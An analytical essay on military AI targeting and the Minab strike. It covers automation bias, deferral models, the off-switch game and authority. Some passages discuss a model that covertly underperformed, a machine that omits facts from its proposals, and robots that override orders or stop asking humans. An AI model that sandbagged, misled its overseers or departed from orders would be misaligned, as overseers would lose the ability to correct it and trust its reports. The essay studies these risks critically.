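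The claim that AI contributed comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They told Bloomberg News, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times carried, that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. They also cited outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. The Central Command team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. The officials did not know whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

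Nobody has shown that software chose on its own to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says people kept the final decision about what to strike and when. Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to examine both Minab and the aborted boarding of the Chinese ship. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

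The staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, so they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The commanders made the opposite mistake when they reportedly bypassed correct warnings about the old intelligence. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* adds that the old records came from two databases, an older one and the AI-powered platform meant to replace it.

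The commanders may also have accepted a backlog. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's report that analysts could not update every record in time. They rechecked mobile and more dangerous targets first, which makes sense if the aim is to hit missiles before they are moved. Fixed sites such as the one in Minab went largely unverified, although a building's use can change over the years.

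Even a published finding that AI contributed to the strike would not establish how much. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American officials misidentified the building and their databases failed to show that the embassy had moved. That error required no learned judgement, and the stale record in Minab could also have led to the strike without Maven. The strongest argument against the software concerns its speed. Officials said that staff once spent hours preparing target lists and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. Those hours would have given someone more chances to look at the satellite image and see a football pitch.

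### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The table sorts the cases by who was right. Minab appears twice because the accounts describe different parts of the same process.

| | The machine was right | The machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People followed it | No famous cases | Patriot shootdowns; the recommendation to strike the Minab site |
| People rejected or misread it | USS Vincennes; the reported warnings about old data before Minab | Petrov; the Chinese ship, after a late check |

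The empty cell surely has the most cases in practice. When a radar operator accepts a correct warning and the ship turns away, no one holds an inquiry. Most harmless mistakes also go unrecorded, such as when an analyst ignores a correct flag and nothing happens. People remember the cases that killed many people or nearly started a war.

The rate of automation bias is the share of wrong machine outputs that people follow. For algorithm aversion, it is the share of correct outputs that people reject, counting only outputs that contradict their own judgement. Famous cases provide a few examples of each error but don't show how often people faced such outputs, so they can't establish either rate. Even if ten disasters came from following machines and two from ignoring them, officers might still ignore machines far too often, because following them could be much more common or its failures easier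 to see.

The machines in these cases also differ greatly from learned models. Aegis, the Soviet satellites and the 2003 Patriot software mostly followed rules that engineers had written. The cases show how people behave under stress in front of a screen, but they can't show how often an officer would reject the output of a learned model whose errors are less predictable.

### The aircraft-identification experiments

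Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed an experiment that counts the total number of cases, so that a rate can be calculated. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

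Participants then completed ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds and part or all of a feature hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. In one of the nine conditions, participants were told that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

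*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more likely to follow its mistaken advice than no introduction would.

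In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages include the trials in which the AI was right, where nobody could make that mistake. After adjusting for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and accuracy in practice, cadets made it in 8.3% of trials with wrong advice (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

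The cause of the gap is less certain. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, but the statistical model found no link between AI background and following wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a good reason to ignore an algorithm. Practice accuracy had no clear effect in the model either, but it was based on only five pictures, which is a rough measure of skill.

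The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all volunteers from one American course, most were men, and none had yet served as an officer. They answered three years after the civilians. Some researchers had feared that people in military training would be unusually prone to automation bias. The experiment is good evidence that they need not be, but little evidence of how a senior officer would behave weeks into a war.

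The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, and it would be in an army with honest testing. But in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so the descriptions carried no information about accuracy. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could mislead the officers who pay most attention to such descriptions.

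### How common is algorithm aversion?

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%. This would mean that cadets ignored a right answer about eleven times as often as they accepted a wrong one, but the number of trials casts doubt on this.

According to the text, Kahn and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets over five easier rounds should have produced about

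236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

trials with AI advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right at random half the time, so it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of these, or 262. The paper reports 516 trials. The civilian figures show the same pattern, with about 1,560 trials to be expected in all, 780 of them contradictions, and 1,592 reported.

The totals therefore seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. The paper defines following advice as switching to match it. If a cadet called an aircraft friendly, the AI correctly agreed and the cadet kept the answer, the trial would then count as a rejection of correct advice. The paper does not confirm this inference, but the totals are hard to explain otherwise.

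A rough correction is to exclude the trials in which the cadets already agreed with the AI's correct advice. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, the cadets received correct advice 258 times and did not switch in 229 of those trials. Suppose their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. They would already have agreed with the advice about 199 times, and so rejected it about 30 times. The timed pictures were harder than the practice ones, and if first answers were right only 65% of the time, the number of rejections rises to about 61. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times. On these assumptions, aversion (rejecting correct advice) is still the more common mistake, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 3.

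The corrected rates differ because cadets were usually right at first, so they had fewer chances to reject good advice. They kept a wrong answer in roughly half to two thirds of the cases where correct advice contradicted it, but gave up a right answer in only 10 to 12% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it. Refusing to change their answers hurt the cadets more than changing them too easily, though a better estimate would need the researchers' trial-by-trial data.

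The cadets also probably did not dislike algorithms. They switched in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. Elsewhere the paper gives their overall switching rate as 14% without explaining the discrepancy, so the exact values may be unreliable. But people who ignore a human and a machine equally often are probably just attached to their first answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate cadets' distrust of the system from confidence in their own judgement.

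### Officers' trust in AI

Researchers have surveyed soldiers about whether they trust AI. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, has studied cadets' attitudes with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He has also run a conjoint experiment in the American military, in which participants judge invented systems whose features vary at random, to show how much each feature matters to them. In Kahn and colleagues' summary of this research, people trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how the military should use and oversee it.

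The West Point cadets had similar views. They were more excited about AI than the civilians were, and more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

In this experiment, the trust in AI that participants reported did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. An officer can sincerely say in a survey that machines need close supervision and then approve a target without opening the satellite image. She may be tired, or her commander may be waiting, and a questionnaire about trust does not measure either.

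### Time pressure and volume

The aircraft experiment put participants under time pressure, but it cannot isolate the effect of that pressure. The harder rounds combined less visible aircraft with tighter time limits and always came after the easier ones, so any change between them could come from difficulty, time pressure or fatigue. The main comparison between cadets and civilians also excludes the harder rounds, because participants who could not see a feature had no way to check the advice.

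The task also differs from targeting in that participants had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer reviewing a target in Maven usually starts with the recommendation, and may have no prior opinion about the building for it to contradict. Committing to an answer beforehand probably makes people harder to sway, so the 8.3% could understate how often a reviewer in her position would approve a wrong target.

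Real systems are also right more often than the algorithm in the experiment, which was wrong half the time. Higher accuracy makes each recommendation safer to follow but can make people less watchful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 proposals and found them all correct has some reason to check the next one less carefully. But if 2% of proposals are wrong, about four of the next 200 will be, and she won't know in advance which ones.

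The more targets a machine proposes, the less carefully people can review each one. Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 167 hours, which would require seven people working around the clock. At one minute each, a single officer could finish in about 17 hours. She would have roughly as long per target as the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, but the crew also faced what appeared to be an incoming missile. Unlike a crew under attack, a headquarters can allow more time for each review by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets.

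Time pressure can also push people towards rejecting a machine. The Vincennes crew kept to their own mistaken picture of the situation, while the Patriot crews followed the software's. They all had too little time to seek a second source, so they relied on what they already expected or had learned to trust. The commanders who reportedly set aside the machine's warnings about Iranian targets also kept to the existing plan, and heeding the warnings would have taken longer.

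This is why a record of human approval is weak evidence of human control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, on 16 September 2026. Witnesses argued that an approval button does not show that a person controls the decision, since AI has cut some targeting decisions from hours to minutes. Oktenli makes a related argument about confidence scores in the opinion article *Military AI*. If an officer defers to a figure of 87% that she cannot interpret, the log will still record that a human decided.

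A quick approval may still be sound if analysts and lawyers have already spent days on the target, as they often do with fixed sites. An investigator trying to tell a real decision from a formality would need to know what the approving officer looked at, how long she had, whether she could have refused without trouble, and how often she and her colleagues refused.

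## When would deferring to the machine give better decisions?

Officers sometimes follow a machine that is wrong and sometimes reject one that is right, and training that corrects one habit can cause the other. Which habit does more damage depends on who is usually right when the officer and the machine disagree, and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Even if deferring to the machine would lead to better expected outcomes, that would not by itself give the machine authority over an officer.

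### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a program and a commander each judge whether a vehicle is hostile. The program is right 95% of the time and the commander 90%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Because the question is yes-or-no, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the program is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and only the commander in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. They therefore disagree in 14% of cases, and the program is right in 68% of those. The program is wrong in 5% of all cases but in nearly a third of disagreements, because the commander is right in 90% of the cases the program gets wrong.

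Now suppose they move to unfamiliar terrain, where the program's accuracy falls to 70% and the commander's stays at 90%. They disagree in 34% of cases, and the commander is right in 79% of them.

An overall accuracy figure does not show this change. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, the program is right 92.5% of the time overall, still more often than the commander. A staff that knew only the two averages would therefore always follow the program. But the staff would be right 94.5% of the time if it followed the program in familiar cases and the commander in unfamiliar ones.

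Much larger drops in accuracy have happened in tests. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that performed well until the sensor and viewing angle changed. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021 that the program was then right about 25% of the time while rating its confidence at 90%. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Its models have changed since then. The figures also seem to be for naming an object from many possibilities. Maven and an analyst can disagree on a name and both be wrong, so the arithmetic for yes-or-no questions applies only loosely.

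### Shared errors and stated confidence

People and programs often work from the same imagery and records, so their errors overlap. The middle column of the table assumes that both are wrong in 3% of cases, instead of the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent.

| | Familiar conditions, independent errors | Familiar conditions, shared errors | Unfamiliar conditions, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
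| Machine's accuracy | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Commander's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cases in which they disagree | 14% | 9% | 34% |
| Machine right when they disagree | 68% | 78% | 21% |
| Both wrong when they agree | 0.6% | 3.3% | 4.5% |

When the human and the machine tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of their disagreements. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right, because in familiar conditions the chance that both are wrong when they agree rises nearly sixfold.

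An overlap of this size is realistic, at least outside the military. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and models on questions such as whether an AI system was being deceptive or biased. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, close to the 0.38 that the middle column of the table implies. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.60, so a group of people was a better check on a model than a second model was. This problem may be getting worse, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

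The people and the model were each right on about 62 to 65% of the questions. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right on 78 to 79%, but that gain is hard to get in practice. When *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) simply combined human and AI judgements, accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher than with AI alone. The people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so adding human judgements could improve accuracy only a little.

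Officers can also count shared evidence twice. Say an old site record makes it 80% likely that a building is a barracks, which is odds of 4 to 1. An officer and a program both rely on that record, and the program reports 80%. If she treats the program as an independent source, she multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and becomes 94% sure, although she has learned nothing new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. In the paper's model, a weak program that shares a moderate amount of evidence with its user makes her decisions worse than they would be without it, while a strong enough program improves them. If programs keep improving and people never learn to use them better, letting the machine decide alone eventually gives the best results. That conclusion assumes that everyone agrees on how bad each kind of mistake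 is.

Following whichever party is more confident can lead to bad decisions even when the program and the commander are both perfectly calibrated. Suppose the program rates 100 vehicles as 10% likely to be hostile, and ten of them are. The commander rates 50 vehicles as 80% likely to be hostile, and 40 of them are. Ten vehicles are on both lists. They could be the ten hostile vehicles on the program's list or the ten harmless ones on the commander's, and both parties would be perfectly calibrated either way. A staff that follows the more confident party will treat all ten as harmless, because the program is 90% sure they are harmless and the commander is only 80% sure they are hostile. The staff could be wrong about every one.

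*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general version of this. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will in some situations be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it practically always follows the same party. It can safely follow the other party when that party is completely certain, since a calibrated party that states 100% is always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other step in only to correct obvious errors. Their theorem is about the worst case, and a sensible rule may work well most of the time. But a staff could only know that if it knew the two parties' errors were independent or had records of how they had performed together.

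### Unequal costs

Following the party more likely to be right does not always give the better decision. Suppose a strike on a real target is worth +10 compared with holding fire, and a strike on a protected building is worth −30. If *p* is the chance that the target is real, the expected value of a strike is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrongful strike divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a correct one.

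Suppose half of all candidate targets are real, the program is right 95% of the time and the commander 90%, their errors are independent, and each is as likely to miss a real target as to misidentify a false one. When only the program calls something a target, there is a 68% chance that it is one. The program is probably right, but a strike would still lose about 3 points on average. When only the commander calls it a target, the chance is 32%, and a strike would lose even more. The best policy is therefore to strike only when both call it a target, rather than always follow the same side when they disagree.

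Other decisions have the opposite stakes. If moving a field hospital's patients into shelter has a value of +30 when an attack comes and −10 when it does not, moving them is the better choice whenever the probability of an attack is above 25%. The hospital should then act on a warning from either the program or the commander, even if the other disagrees.

### The off-switch game

A machine that can act on its own may do better by asking a human first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when this is so, using a game between a human and a robot whose only goal is to produce value for the human. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

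The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it, which yields *U*, or switch the robot off, which yields 0. A rational human allows the action only when *U* is not negative, so waiting yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other options. It is strictly better on average whenever the robot believes *U* could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision gives it information about which is true.

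Consider an ordered strike that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −30 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 12 = −6 on average, and abstaining yields 0. A human who always knew which case it was would approve only the good strikes, for an average of 6. A human who errs with probability *e* blocks that share of the good strikes and approves the same share of the bad ones, so asking her yields

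0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 30 = 6 − 18*e*.

Asking beats abstaining as long as *e* is below one third. With a 10% error rate, it is worth 4.2.

The kind of error the human makes also matters. Blocking every good strike would lose 6 points, while approving every bad one would lose 12. Asking an officer who approves everything yields −6, the same as acting without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the officer erred this way, wrongly blocking 27% of the good strikes but approving only 5% of the bad ones, asking her would still yield 3.8.

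The more confident the machine is, the less it gains by asking. If it puts the chance of the good outcome at 95%, acting is worth 8 and asking is worth 9.5 − 11*e*, so asking is better only if the human errs less than about 14% of the time. At 99%, the limit is 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

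This reasoning depends on the machine's confidence being accurate. Suppose the Air Force's program had treated its 90% as the chance that a strike was good. It would have expected +6 from acting, but at the true rate of 25%, the average would have been −20. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too little confidence is also a problem, since a robot that is unsure of everything keeps asking and is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

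Military machines often have information that the human lacks, which the original game rules out. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases always asking the human can be a mistake, even if she is perfectly rational. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is old or new, the assistant knows which system the code suits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), while old code on the new system fails without crashing it (−1).

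If the assistant always asks, the human can base her decision only on whether her own system is old or new. She refuses when it is old and agrees when it is new, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code.

They would do better still if the assistant told her which code it had. She would then run only matching code, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the machine can pass on everything it has observed, leaving every decision to a rational human is among the best policies. Partial communication does not guarantee this, and can even make it optimal for the machine to ask less often. This gives an officer a reason to want the evidence behind a machine's verdict as well as the verdict. If the machine can give her that evidence in a form she can use, its greater knowledge is no longer a reason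 to let it decide.

### When departing from an order helps

A commander usually gives an order before the machine has proposed anything. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a series of rounds, in each of which a human orders one of several actions. She knows what she wants but sometimes picks the wrong action, most often when two options are close in value. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a military vehicle might include fuel saved and enemy armour stopped. The robot sees the features but not the weights she gives them, so it estimates the weights from all her orders so far. It then takes the action that scores best on those estimates, even if she ordered a different one.

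Milli and colleagues call the robot's expected gain over following orders its autonomy advantage. With a correct model of the human, the best possible robot is never expected to do worse than one that always obeys, and it obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. The robot gains by inferring what she generally wants from many orders, any one of which may be a mistake. The more often she errs, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of her aims. This is a mathematical case for serving a commander's intent over her literal order.

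The advantage can turn negative if the robot's model of the commander's aims leaves something out. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that lacked some of the features departed from orders too often, and a few did worse than blind obedience. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than blind obedience. Suppose the vehicle at the bridge has a model that includes armour and fuel but not the field hospital. It may then treat an order to stay at the bridge as a mistake, and it will tend to depart from orders exactly when the hospital is the reason for them.

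Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation, and counts how often it would have followed an order after estimating the weights from that order alone. With the right features and the estimation method they recommend, it should nearly always have followed. If the count is lower than that, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. This check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others. It could still miss a feature that does not affect the first ten orders, such as a hospital set up on the twentieth day.

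The model also treats the human's mistakes as random slips. A commander who keeps ordering strikes on the wrong buildings because her records are old makes the same mistake every time, so the robot's estimate of her aims would include that mistake as if it were an aim. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Carey's related objection to the off-switch game, summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, is that the game's assurances hold only if the machine's whole model of human aims is right. Carey would prefer a system that obeys a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works.

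### Learning to defer

Developers can also train a system to decide in advance which cases to keep and which to pass to a person. This is called learning to defer. A classifier *h* gives an answer for each input *x*, and a second component, the rejector *r*, either uses that answer (*r* = 0) or passes the case to a human expert (*r* = 1). Let *y* be the true answer and *m* the expert's answer. The standard objective, as set out by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, is to minimise

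E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + *r*(*x*) · 1(*m* ≠ *y*)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is the error rate of the whole team, made up of the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. The ideal rejector passes a case on whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the likeliest answer. Applied to the earlier example, it would keep the familiar vehicles and pass the unfamiliar ones to the commander, and so reach 94.5%.

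Training adjusts a model in small steps, but an error count jumps between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show which way to adjust. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) supplied a smooth substitute that leads to the same ideal rule. It adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and rewards the model for putting more probability on the true answer and, when the expert was right, on "defer" as well. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lets the penalty for deferring vary with the case, the true answer and the expert. This partly accounts for some mistakes being worse than others, though the machine's own mistakes still all count the same.

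For each training case, developers need a joint record of the input, the true answer and the expert's answer, as Peng and colleagues' theorem requires. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, report that a shortage of expert data is an obstacle to using these systems even in peacetime. They address this by generating artificial labels from a few examples of each expert's work.

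War makes it harder to tell whether deferring to the machine would give better decisions. An army may never learn what was inside a building, especially one it decided not to strike. Its logs usually record whether an officer approved a recommendation, but not what she would have decided before seeing it. Artificial labels can simulate an officer's answers, but they can't establish what was inside the building. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and that both may be lacking in war.

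A staff would need about 30 disagreements with verified outcomes to distinguish a program that is right in 68% of disagreements from one that is right in half. At a disagreement rate of 14%, that means around 220 cases, a modest number by commercial standards. But the staff would need a new set of cases for each kind of terrain and each change in enemy tactics, and perhaps for each commander.

Some military tasks do produce this evidence quickly. A drone hits or misses its target, often on camera. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone engagements from 10–20% to 70–80%, because it does not depend on the pilot's skill or on a radio link that the enemy can jam. This is a strong case for letting the machine steer, but not for letting it choose targets. Ihor Matviyuk,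 who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final strike to an operator.

Learning to defer also removes the person from every case the machine decides itself. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the human always decides and the system chooses only what information to show. An army that wanted a human in the loop for every strike could use this design, though a program that controls what an officer sees still has considerable influence over her decision.

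### Assumptions that fail in war

All these calculations require someone to put a number on the harm. In the strike example, the answer depended on setting it at −30. If the staff had set it at −12, the same 60% chance of a good result would have made the strike worth +1.2, and a machine that followed the formula would have recommended it. More accurate predictions do not show which figure is right. A staff can at least work out where the recommendation changes, here at −15, and check whether its plausible estimates of the harm fall on both sides of that figure.

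Error rates also have to stay roughly stable. CSIS reports that target-recognition models in Ukraine constantly need new data because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. Human accuracy also shifts; Mou and colleagues cite Alshabibi and colleagues, who found that 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases early in the morning but only 72% later the same morning. Mou and colleagues trained a system to track such changes and pass fewer cases to a tired expert. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, it raised a standard accuracy score from 0.79 to 0.84. But the system gets data on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it passes to her, so if it stops passing them, it cannot detect when she has recovered. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) warns that deferral may even change her accuracy, because it alters the mix of cases she sees.

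The off-switch game also assumes that the machine describes its proposal honestly and obeys the answer. If it leaves the refugees out of its description of an artillery plan, the human's error rate rises and neither she nor her superiors will know. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed, which shows that a model's work can mislead people in roughly this way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds messages to the game and has to make truthfulness a separate requirement, because wanting to help the human does not guarantee it. An enemy who can jam or fake the link between the human and the machine can defeat even an honest machine.

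Finally, asking the human takes time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that once each question carries a penalty, even a robot that shares the human's aims will sometimes act without asking. In the strike example, with a human who errs 10% of the time, asking is still better than abstaining if the delay lowers the payoff by less than 4.2. But if the machine is justifiably 95% sure, asking gains only 0.4 over acting, and a short delay can cancel that gain. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review targets. If they are right, time pressure makes the human's answer less useful as well as making delay more harmful.

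The harm done by a delay varies greatly between targets. An incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, while a building that has stood in the same place for years will usually still be there tomorrow, so taking time to check it again does little harm. For fast engagements, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes moving people from control of each action to mission command. The commander then in effect makes her decisions before the fighting starts. This avoids delay during the engagement, but she decides without having seen the case, and her error rate depends on how well she foresaw it.

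## Does better judgement give a machine authority, and who answers for the outcome?

If a program is right in most of its disagreements with a commander, she has good reason to believe it, but its accuracy does not oblige her to obey it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone is in charge because they know best.

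The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis carries theoretical authority, and a colonel's order carries practical authority. When a program labels a lorry "launcher", the label has at most theoretical authority. A ranked list of targets with aircraft already assigned comes closer to an order, even if it is labelled a recommendation.

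### Raz's account of authority

Joseph Raz's *The Problem of Authority* restates the best-known theory that derives practical authority from good judgement. On this theory, a person has authority over someone who would probably act better on the reasons she already has by treating that person's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons herself. For example, a convoy driver who wants to avoid mines will do better by keeping to the lane an engineer has marked than by inspecting the road herself, so the engineer has authority over her on that subject.

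Raz added several conditions. The engineer should base the marking on things that matter to the driver, such as where the mines are. The driver should let the marking replace her own guesses about the road, because the engineer has already taken the state of the road into account. Deciding well must also matter more than deciding for oneself, as it does with minefields but usually not with friendships. Finally, the driver must be able to form a reliable belief that the engineer meets these conditions, as Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

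A program that is more accurate than a commander, and so seems to pass the main test, can still serve her better as an adviser than as a superior. In the earlier strike example, a correct strike was worth +10, a wrongful one −30, and half of the candidate targets were real. A commander who relies on her own 90% accuracy gains an average of 3 points per candidate. If she treats the output of a 95% accurate program as binding, she gains 4. But if she strikes only when she and the program both identify a target, she gains 4.2. Letting the output replace her judgement, as Raz's theory requires, would discard the information in her own assessment. The exceptions are when she combines the two assessments badly or has no time to form her own. A ship's crew may well lack that time when missiles are seconds away.

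The other conditions are harder to meet. If developers trained a model on a poor proxy, such as resemblance to past suspects, its output does not follow the reasons that apply to an officer. The officer also needs evidence that the model works. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that Raz does not require people to understand an authority's reasoning, only to be able to assess its record. That is easier for a missile defence system, whose interceptions engineers can count, than for a program that identifies hidden headquarters, because few people can count how often it is right.

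*Authority and Expertise* raises a related difficulty. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for the other person's unreliability, so the justification fails if deciding when to obey is as hard as the original problem. An officer who cannot tell a school from a barracks in an unfamiliar town may also be unable to tell whether a model trained elsewhere works there. Raz answered a similar worry by proposing that people depart from a directive only when it is clearly mistaken. This, like Peng and colleagues' proposal, works only if the officer can recognise a clear mistake.

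### Accountability and democratic control

Other critics think Raz's test leaves out an essential part of authority, which is that people must answer to whoever holds it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. If the client ignores the advice, she may lose money, but she has not wronged the adviser and does not have to answer to him. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) therefore argues that doing better by following someone's directives is the wrong kind of reason to credit that person with authority. Raz replied that someone can have a duty to follow a directive without owing that duty to whoever issued it.

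Even if Raz is right about duties in general, Darwall's example describes a military program well. An officer who ignores Maven may have to explain herself to her superior, but she owes Maven no explanation. A superior can make it a duty to act on the program's output. If a commander orders her units to hold fire whenever the program classifies a building as protected, her soldiers must act on the classification because she ordered them to. She can withdraw the order, and she answers for giving it.

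Democratic control supports the same arrangement. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that showing a decision was right does not show that the proper authority made it through a proper procedure. In a democracy, voters choose and can remove the leaders who appoint commanders. They cannot hold a program to account this way, and NSPM-11 accordingly defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. But elected leaders can authorise a ship's defences to fire automatically, as they authorise central banks to set interest rates. Democratic control requires that someone with authority made that choice and can reverse it.

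Under the traditional rules for a just war, only a proper political authority may start one. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, worries that if a state leaves autonomous weapons on watch in peacetime and they respond to a suspected threat with no human involved, fighting could begin without any government having decided on it. The objection is much weaker for a missile that steers itself towards a target an officer selected.

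People harmed by a strike, such as the parents of a child killed in Minab, can also reasonably demand that someone explain the decision, admit any fault and face the consequences. A language model could write them an explanation, but it could not resign, stand trial or apologise in a way that would matter to them.

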